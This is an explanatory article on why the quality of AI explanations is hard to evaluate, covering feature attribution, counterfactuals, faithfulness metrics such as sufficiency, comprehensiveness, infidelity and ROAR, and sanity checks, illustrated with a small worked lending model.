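# Why the quality of AI explanations is hard to evaluate

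## What an AI explanation is and what it is meant to do

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of the work concerns machine learning models, whose behaviour comes from fitting data and not from rules a programmer wrote. Such a model may contain millions of adjustable numbers, and someone who could read them all might still not know why it rejected a particular loan application. MYCIN, a medical AI program of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues recount in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). The name XAI came later, from a project of the US defence research agency DARPA.

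Banks, hospitals and regulators now ask for explanations, sometimes because the law requires it, and researchers have developed many methods for producing them. There is still no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation relied largely on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it", and their criticism still applies.

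### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one that people can read

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow its own decision rule. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) add that an interpretable model must stay small enough for a person to understand. They prefer such models where feasible, but nobody knows how to build a large language model that way, so post-hoc methods are the only option for many current systems.

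A very small example helps here. Suppose a lender scores each applicant with the formula

s = 0.1 + 0.6·max(A, B) + 0.2·C

where A stands for a steady income, B for large savings and C for a clean payment record. Each is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not, and max(A, B) is 1 as soon as either income or savings is present. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Applicant 1 has all three and scores 0.9. Applicant 2 has only the clean payment record, scores 0.3, and the lender refuses the loan.

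This model is interpretable because a reader can see from the formula that income and savings are substitutes, that an applicant needs one of them, and that the payment record affects the score but never the decision. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that the "best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", and nobody would need a post-hoc method to explain this one. The model is useful here because we can check an explanation against its formula, which we can't do with a real neural network because it has no readable formula.

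### The main forms of explanation

Feature attribution is the most common tool among the practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed. It gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to an output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a well-known method called LIME. LIME makes many copies of an input with some features switched off, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. The procedure doesn't require access to the model's internals. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have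 no connection with either subject.

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee built their popular method SHAP on them. The calculation starts from a reference input, which is used for comparison. For the lending model, this could be an applicant with none of the model's features switched on, who scores 0.1. The calculation then switches on applicant 1's features one at a time and records how much the score rises at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the rises for each feature.

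| Order of switching on | Income (A) adds | Savings (B) adds | Record (C) adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The Shapley values are therefore 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to 0.8, the difference between the reference score of 0.1 and applicant 1's score of 0.9. The 0.3 for savings is an average over orders, but it is easy to misread as the amount applicant 1's score would drop without the savings. The score would not drop at all as long as the income remained.

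Part of the appeal of Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee argued that no other additive attribution has all three of these properties: the values sum to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) corrects the argument. The theorem must also assume a fourth property, symmetry, which gives equal values to features that play the same role, because symmetry does not follow from the other three. In the lending model, if the order is always A, B, C, the attributions are 0.6, 0 and 0.2. These have all three properties, but they credit income and not savings, although the two play the same role in the formula.

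A rationale is a subset of the input identified as the basis of the output. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), which deals with text, requires that the selected words be few and that they suffice for nearly the same prediction as the whole input. For applicant 1, the payment record combined with either income or savings is a rationale for the score of 0.9. Income alone gives a score of 0.7, which is enough for approval.

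A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the output to change. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Ideally the change is the smallest one that works, though Wachter and colleagues think that several different counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one. Applicant 2 has two counterfactuals, since either a steady income or large savings would have given a score of 0.9. The lender can find both by running the model on altered inputs, without disclosing the formula.

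The remaining forms of explanation belong to larger models. Concept-based explanations use ideas that a person would recognise instead of raw inputs such as pixels. In the method of *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), an analyst defines a concept after training by collecting examples of it, such as pictures of striped things, and then measures how much it influences the network's predictions. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm by Pythagoras's theorem and that the three sides add up to 30 cm. The model generates this text in the same way as any other text, and Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should take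 it as an explanation without further checks, even though it reads like a record of the computation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the lender writes to applicant 2 that it refused the loan because of a short employment history. A loan officer would find nothing odd in the letter, which resembles thousands of others, but the model has no input for length of employment. Martens and colleagues use almost the same case to illustrate an unfaithful explanation.

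Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that many papers conflated the two and that most didn't specify which one they were evaluating, and they urged researchers to distinguish them. They worried about cases such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge will assume that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and if it is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

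Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion should not be used to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better human performance with explanations does not show that they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model worked.

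They cite Lundberg and Lee's paper as one of those that blur the distinction. In one of its experiments, crowdworkers heard a story about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, so the group received $5, and the participants had to divide the credit. Their answers agreed much better with Shapley values (which give the men $3, $2 and nothing) than with the output of rival methods. Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model, which is reasonable for a rule this simple (it is the same max function as in the lending model). The experiment is evidence that Shapley values fit people's sense of how to share credit, but not that they accurately represent a large neural network, which the crowdworkers could not judge.

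Jacovi and Goldberg treat the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" as one that needs testing like any other. They cite attention, a component of language models that shows how strongly the model weights each word. Some researchers had taken those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg also think total faithfulness is out of reach, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They ask for a graded notion instead, in which an explanation can be faithful enough for a given kind of model or region of inputs, but nobody has settled how to grade it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from late 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to use proxies that rest on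 different assumptions.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Faithfulness is difficult to achieve, and people also want explanations for different reasons. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, groups these reasons by role. Developers want to debug and improve a model, and the newsgroup classifier is a typical case where explanations helped. Decision-makers, such as doctors or loan officers, want to know how far to trust an output. Regulators and auditors want to establish whether a system is legal, fair and safe. People affected by an output want to challenge it or obtain a better one. The business that owns the system wants to know what the system can do and whether it complies with the rules.

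Wachter and colleagues distinguish three aims of explanations for people affected by a decision: understanding why it was made, having grounds to contest it, and knowing what to change to succeed next time. The two counterfactuals for applicant 2 serve the third aim well. They are of little use to an auditor who wants to know whether the lender treats two groups of applicants differently, because that depends on the model's behaviour over many cases. A developer would want to know that income and savings are interchangeable, which the pair of 0.3s does not show.

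Even one person may need different explanations at different times. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) points out that a doctor wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when learning to use it, and the reasons for a patient's score when treating that patient. The paper recommends starting with the questions people have. Interviews with 20 designers, covering 16 applications of machine learning, produced a bank of more than 50 questions in nine categories, including why the system did not give a different output and how to change the case to get one.

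Some of these wishes conflict. If a bank tells a refused applicant that an income above $3,000 would have been enough, the applicant learns what to aim for, but the bank has revealed its threshold. Martens and colleagues describe this and several other awkward cases from credit scoring. They also observe that people who ask for a causal account may want something the method cannot provide. A faithful explanation of the model can answer "why did the system deny me credit" but not "why am I not credit-worthy". One of the five purposes they list for explanations is to increase acceptance of the system. A plausible explanation can increase acceptance without being faithful, so a company that measures success by acceptance has little reason to notice when its explanations are unfaithful.

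### Three levels of evaluation

Much of the field's vocabulary for testing explanations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim. They start from the view that some systems need no explanation, either because errors have minor consequences or because long use has validated the system, as with sorting letters by postal code. An explanation is needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. For example, a lender may want a fair model but be unable to write down everything that fairness requires. An explanation at least lets a person inspect what the formal statement left out. The proper test of an explanation would then be whether it helps with these missing requirements, and Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of test by how directly each one measures that help.

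Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on the real task. If a system is meant to help doctors with diagnoses, doctors make diagnoses with it and the researcher counts the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a demanding comparison with how well people do when they are given explanations written by other people. Such studies give the strongest evidence, but they cost the most because experts are scarce and expensive.

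Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They might instead predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. This tests simulatability, which is how well a person or another model can predict the model's outputs with the explanation's help. In a third design, participants say what change to the input would produce a different output. Someone who has seen only the Shapley values for applicant 1 might be asked for the lending model's score without savings. They might well subtract 0.3 and answer 0.6, but the correct score is 0.9.

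Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property as a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses, and computes it. This requires few resources and is repeatable, and Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the property mattered. They left open which stand-ins suit which real tasks.

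### What researchers and practitioners do in practice

That problem is still open, as are many others. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2024), a manifesto by researchers from computer science, philosophy, psychology and other disciplines, lists 28 unsolved problems in nine categories. The 2023 preprint stated that no gold standard exists for a good explanation, and that evaluators often skip studies with users. Many criteria have been proposed, however. At a 2025 seminar documented by Stumpf, Teso and Daly in *Explainability in Focus*, the philosopher Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating XAI systems in 160 publications, with many of the properties overlapping or going by several names.

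Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve. 56% included what they described as tests of faithfulness, and 11% included user studies.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, read each paper and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about it. It recorded what the papers claimed without judging the claims, so the 56% includes every paper that reported a faithfulness test, whether or not the test was sound. To check the model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The 77% is reliable as a rough estimate.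 The two figures of 11% are less certain because they are no larger than the measured error rate, although the share of papers with user studies hardly varied between conferences (from 9% to 11%). The sample also leaves out the conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. At two conferences in neighbouring fields, computer vision and language processing, the same procedure found user studies in nearly 20% of papers.

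Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that LIME's users must choose how wide a neighbourhood of altered copies to consider, and that nobody has specified what this choice is supposed to mean. For applicant 1, if the copies are all eight combinations of the three features, weighted equally, the fitted coefficients are 0.3 for income, 0.3 for savings and 0.2 for the payment record. If a copy's weight is instead halved for each feature in which it differs from applicant 1, the coefficients for income and savings drop to 0.2 each. They approach zero as the neighbourhood narrows further, because close to applicant 1 the loss of either one makes no difference. The model and the applicant are the same throughout, and without a definition of what the attribution should measure, nobody can say which setting is correct.

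The same paper includes a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, who had used post-hoc methods. When asked about difficulties, 15 of them (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The most common way to check correctness was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument tests plausibility. About 35% used a quantitative metric, 12% ran a user study, and nearly a quarter had not evaluated correctness. Still, about three quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who had found explanations useful may have been more inclined to respond, and that in earlier research some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

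## How faithfulness is measured and why the measures disagree

Many metrics check an explanation against the model rather than against an expert's opinion. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications and finds more than 360 metrics that evaluate explanations without human participants. It sorts them into 41 groups and lists faithfulness, which it calls fidelity, as one of seven qualities that a metric may address.

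Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that nobody has a correct explanation to compare a method's explanation with. Proving that a method has attractive mathematical properties is not enough to show that it is faithful either. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, note that a method can satisfy several of the axioms researchers have proposed even if it gives every pixel of an image the same relevance.

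Most measures of faithfulness involve an experiment on the model. The evaluator alters the input in a way the explanation suggests, for instance by deleting the features it lists as important, then runs the model again and records how much the score changes. The evaluator repeats this with many alterations and combines the results into one number.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced two measures of this kind together with a benchmark of seven text datasets. For an input x with score s(x) and a rationale R, the definitions are:

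sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure how much the probability of the model's predicted class drops when part of the input is removed. For sufficiency, the model receives only the rationale, and a low value is good because it means the model stays confident. For comprehensiveness, the rationale is removed, and a high value is good because it means the model loses confidence without it.

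Applicant 1 has a steady income (A), large savings (B) and a clean payment record (C), and the lending model gives this applicant a score of 0.9. Deleting a feature means setting it to 0.

| Rationale | Score if only these are kept | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score if these are deleted | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
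| A and C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Income does better than the payment record on sufficiency, because it preserves more of the score, but worse on comprehensiveness, because savings make up for it when it is deleted. The measures also disagree about the two-feature rationales. Income with the payment record is perfect on sufficiency, but income with savings does much better on comprehensiveness.

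Many methods produce attributions, which an evaluator must turn into a rationale before using these measures. DeYoung and colleagues take the words with the highest attributions, using as many words as human annotators marked on average in the dataset. They also average the measures over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, so that the result depends less on one cut-off. For applicant 1, income and savings have the two highest Shapley values. Of the three possible pairs, this pair scores best on comprehensiveness and worst on sufficiency.

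The conflict also occurs with real models. In one of the ERASER datasets, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words by attention and, for comparison, at random. Attention did slightly better than chance on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but clearly worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). Whether attention is more faithful than a random ranking on this dataset therefore depends on which measure is used. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim to have found the best measures, and they described how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

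### Infidelity

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the choice of features and ignore the sizes of the attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that does use the sizes. Let φ be the list of attributions and I a perturbation, meaning the amounts subtracted from each feature. Then

infidelity = average over I of ( I·φ − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

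The term I·φ is the change in score that the attributions predict, and the term in square brackets is the change that actually occurs. Lower values are better because they mean the two changes are closer. When the perturbations delete features that are either 0 or 1, as in the lending model, the predicted change is the sum of the deleted features' attributions.

Two possible attributions for applicant 1 are (0, 0, 0.2), which credits only the payment record, and the Shapley values, (0.3, 0.3, 0.2).

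| Deleted | Actual drop in score | Drop predicted by (0, 0, 0.2) | Drop predicted by (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

If the evaluator deletes one feature at a time, (0, 0, 0.2) has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.06. If the evaluator deletes income and savings together, (0, 0, 0.2) has an infidelity of 0.36 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0. Deleting only that pair is a weak test, however, because (0.6, 0, 0.2) would also have an infidelity of 0.

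Using every possible deletion does not remove the problem. If all seven combinations count equally, the Shapley values have lower infidelity than (0, 0, 0.2), at 0.051 against 0.103. But the attribution with the lowest infidelity is (0.225, 0.225, 0.125), at 0.032. Its value of 0.125 for the payment record is not the size of that feature's effect, because the payment record adds exactly 0.2 to the score in every case. The lower value partly offsets the errors from income and savings, whose effects no fixed pair of attributions can describe.

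Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each optimal for some choice of perturbation. Very small changes to one feature at a time favour the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with that feature. Deleting whole features one at a time favours occlusion, which reports how much the score drops after each deletion. A particular weighting over sets of features favours Shapley values. The choice of perturbations therefore partly decides the result when an evaluator compares these methods by infidelity. Yeh and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, because the choice can suit the application. For images, they suggest removing square patches, since removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours are still there.

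### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

The lending model's formula gives a sensible score for every combination of features, but a neural network may not do so for combinations absent from its training data. Suppose a lender trains a network on past customers, all of whom had either a steady income or large savings. Deleting both from applicant 1 produces an input unlike any in the training data. If the score drops, the deletion may have removed important information, or the network may be behaving erratically on an unusual input.

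Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. A standard network correctly classified 76.68% of unaltered test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information needed for the task, so most of the original drop must have occurred because the altered images looked unlike those the first network was trained on.

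Testing an explanation by deleting features without retraining the model can make a bad explanation look good. In an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, Hooker and colleagues ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones on top. Deleting features in that order still quickly reduced the existing model's accuracy, as if the ranking had been right.

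Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but think the usual argument is too weak. For a single trained model, they say, the cause of a drop is unambiguous, because replacing the features changed that model's output. They argue instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on the random starting values of training and on settings the designer picked for other reasons. They give the example of a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Deleting the word leaves only a placeholder that never occurred in training, so every explanation depends on the model's arbitrary score for that placeholder.

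The evaluator must also decide what to put in place of a deleted word. Hase and colleagues deleted the same random words in five different ways and used the model's accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered text was to the model. On a dataset of film reviews, replacing the numbers that represent a word with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using a placeholder did. Averaging over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, though it might seem the most natural choice.

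### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") as a remedy. An explanation method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image, and the evaluator replaces the top-ranked share, from 10% up to 90%, with an average colour. The evaluator then trains a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images, averaging over five training runs. Since the new model was trained on images altered in the same way, a drop in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information. On the artificial dataset, ROAR identified the worst possible ranking, because accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones remained.

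The basic methods that Hooker and colleagues tested on three large image datasets did no better than a random ranking. Of the more elaborate methods, which combine many noisy estimates, only two clearly outperformed it. These results are discouraging for methods that were already widely used, but only if ROAR is accepted as a test of faithfulness.

The main difficulty with ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original model used the deleted inputs. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret. For example, a lender's model might use only income, in a town where everyone with a steady income also has large savings. The correct explanation names income. If the evaluator deletes income and retrains, the new model will learn to use savings and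 be just as accurate, so the correct explanation will appear worthless. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing at several levels of deletion to detect such redundancy. ROAR also evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation given to applicant 1 is faithful.

A good ROAR result is not conclusive either. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it can't make a map more informative about it. Yet a standard blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across datasets, methods and deletion levels, and a second kind of smoothing did so in 74, though many of the improvements were small. A later variant called ROAD had the same weakness.

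Deleting pixels according to a blurred map removes connected regions, which destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues deleted half of each image at random, without using the model to choose the pixels. Retrained models reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a rectangle.

They also prove the point with a two-pixel image. Each pixel is on or off at random, and the label is the state of the first one. An attribution map points to one pixel or the other, depending on the model. Suppose every map is replaced with one that always points to the first pixel. The new map contains no information about the model, but the ROAR result improves because deleting the first pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

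Hase and colleagues prefer to prepare the model for deletions during training. They add a copy of each text with most of its words deleted at random, so the deployed model has learned to handle such inputs. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. With this method, an evaluator can test a single explanation of the deployed model, but it does not help an auditor who receives a model trained in the ordinary way. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes a model on altered inputs for the evaluation and reports better results than earlier measures on several kinds of data. Fine-tuning also changes the model, though less drastically than retraining from scratch.

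How a model is trained can change which explanation method appears more faithful. On one dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues compared LIME with Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that almost always lead to the same prediction. Anchors did better on sufficiency with ordinary models (11.9 points against 20.0, where lower is better), but LIME did better with models trained on inputs with words deleted (27.1 against 31.0). Both gaps were larger than the statistical uncertainty. Earlier comparisons that used ordinary models may therefore have ranked methods partly by how well they exploited strange inputs.

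### Are the measures unreliable?

People often respond to these conflicts by treating the measures as flawed. Tomsett and colleagues examined the measures using tests from psychology, where researchers check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results before they trust it. They trained an image classifier, applied four explanation methods to 10,000 test images and used three measures to rank the methods on each image. They also included an edge detector, which highlights outlines in the image and ignores the classifier.

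The rankings varied greatly from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured how well the rankings agreed across images using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if it is random. Researchers often regard values under 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. Without the edge detector, whose rank was more stable than the others, the highest was 0.37. So even a precise average over thousands of images may be a poor guide to which method will be most faithful on the next image. Some of this variation could be genuine, since one method might suit some images better than others.

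The order of deletion mattered even more. When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the most relevant pixels first, where a fast drop in the score is good, SHAP and a gradient method did best. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, where a slow drop is good, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best, and the gradient method came last. They traced part of this to the replacement colour. Filling the plain areas of an image with an average colour removes little information, which benefits any method that marks edges as relevant. They caution that they studied one network and one task, so their experiment shows that such measures can be unreliable but not how often they are.

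Later studies tested the metrics themselves. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees, which are simple enough that the correct explanations are known. They found that even the best metric deviated by 30% from the score it should have given a perfect explanation, and concluded that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use. For concept-based explanations, *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) proposes checking whether a metric gives similar results when it is repeated or applied to a different part of the data.

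### Or do they answer different questions?

None of this explains why the measures disagree about applicant 1, because the lending model is fully known, its scores are exact, and no combination of features is out of distribution for it. Noise therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the requirement that a faithful explanation describe the model's behaviour accurately is incomplete, because accuracy can only be judged once it is clear what the explanation claims. If a lender gives "income" as the rationale for applicant 1, the word could mean that income was enough for a high score, which is true. It could also mean that the score depended on income, which is false because the savings would have been enough without it.

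In Shanklin and colleagues' framework, an evaluator chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original, then what counts as a favourable response from the model, and finally how to combine the responses into one number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in this form and showed that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Measure | Altered input | Favourable response | Combined by |
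|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any chosen perturbation | Score changes by the predicted amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger drops for sets with larger attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | Score falls | Single comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features replaced in steps | Score falls | Average |
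| Prediction gap, important features | Top-ranked features disturbed | Score changes in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Score stays high | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored in steps | Score is high | Average |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | All other features disturbed | Score stays the same | Average |

The first two measures in the table test whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in the score. The next three test whether the model depends on the features named, and the last three test whether those features are enough on their own. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and compare three attributions for the same output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different one first.

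The rewritten versions of the eight measures show that they define different quantities, so even perfect estimates would disagree. They are therefore not imperfect instruments for the same quantity, which would differ only in how well they estimated it. The disagreement also doesn't come from rival ideas of what faithfulness is, like the ones researchers have about fairness. Researchers with rival ideas would disagree about what kind of evidence counts, and some might insist on the model's internal computation, for instance, and others on its outputs. But all eight measures judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs.

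The argument against the noise view is convincing for these eight measures, as applicant 1 illustrates. The argument against rival concepts is weaker because the framework covers only measures that compare scores. It excludes ROAR, which changes the model, and would also exclude a test that examined a network's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of measures they studied, so a deeper disagreement about faithfulness could still exist outside that group.

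The two accounts can also both be right about different parts of the evidence. Deleting the most relevant pixels first tests whether the classifier depends on them, while deleting the least relevant first tests whether the important ones are enough, so it is unsurprising that the two orders gave different rankings in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment. The edge detector's success, however, seems to owe a lot to the replacement colour, which looks more like a flaw in the measurement. When Tomsett and colleagues changed only the replacement colour, the two sets of results had correlations between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the explanation method. When they reversed only the order of deletion, the correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.77. In that one network, changing the question (the order) usually made more difference than changing the technique (the colour), but both mattered. Shanklin and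 colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement belongs to the question or to the technique.

### Choosing a measure and reading the result

If the requirement is incomplete, the intended use of the explanation has to supply what is missing. Shanklin and colleagues list three kinds of reasons for a choice: what the explanation is supposed to explain, what the applicable rules require, and what purpose the disclosure serves. They apply these to a procedure that researchers at a US bank proposed for selecting the reasons in adverse action notices, the statements that lenders must give to refused applicants. The setting supported some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others. A lender who wants to know whether applicant 1 would still be approved after losing the savings should delete the savings alone. A lender worried about a recession that could take away both income and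 savings should delete them together and expect a different attribution to do well.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that evaluators use several different metrics, treat none as authoritative and report where they disagree. Tomsett and colleagues give much the same advice. Reporting disagreements is useful whether or not the metrics estimate the same thing, but averaging the scores would make sense only if they did. An average of sufficiency and comprehensiveness for applicant 1 would not answer any question the lender had asked.

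Evaluators can use sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity to tell which of two explanations is better, but none of these measures defines how good an explanation has to be. Infidelity also depends on the units of the score. If the lender expressed scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the Shapley values' infidelity would rise from 0.06 to 600, with no change in the model or the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues publish the results of random rationales for comparison, which at least shows whether a method beats chance. A bank or regulator that needs a yes-or-no answer would have to set its own threshold and justify it for the decision at hand.

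## Testing explanation methods where the right answer is known

A more direct test of an explanation method would compare its output with the correct explanation, but nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary trained network. A hospital's training data may label each X-ray with a diagnosis, but it can't label the pixels the network will use, because those depend on what the network learns. Researchers have therefore created special cases in which they know at least part of the correct explanation.

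### Why human annotations are a poor substitute

Some datasets include a kind of answer key. For ERASER, human annotators marked the words that support each label, and an evaluator can check how well an explanation matches them. But the annotators marked the words they would use to reach the label, which may not be the words the model used. In the newsgroup posts, an annotator would have marked words about religion rather than "Posting" and "Host", which the classifier relied on, so a faithful explanation would score badly and an unfaithful one could score well.

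Models may also use real patterns that experts would not think of, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who marked the relevant inputs would probably leave age out, and would then count a correct explanation that includes age as an error.

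### Scrambling the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. An explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses what it has learned. They tested saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image according to its attribution. They computed the map for a trained classifier, then replaced the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers and computed the map for the same image again. They continued down layer by layer until all the weights were random, and measured at each step how similar the map was to the original.

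In a second version, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it computes the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and the same was true of guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from guided backpropagation looked sharp and convincing but closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model.

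Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several rounds of scrambling, but the signs of the attributions changed so much that their rank correlation with the original attributions fell to about zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that don't modify the gradient calculation respond to scrambling.

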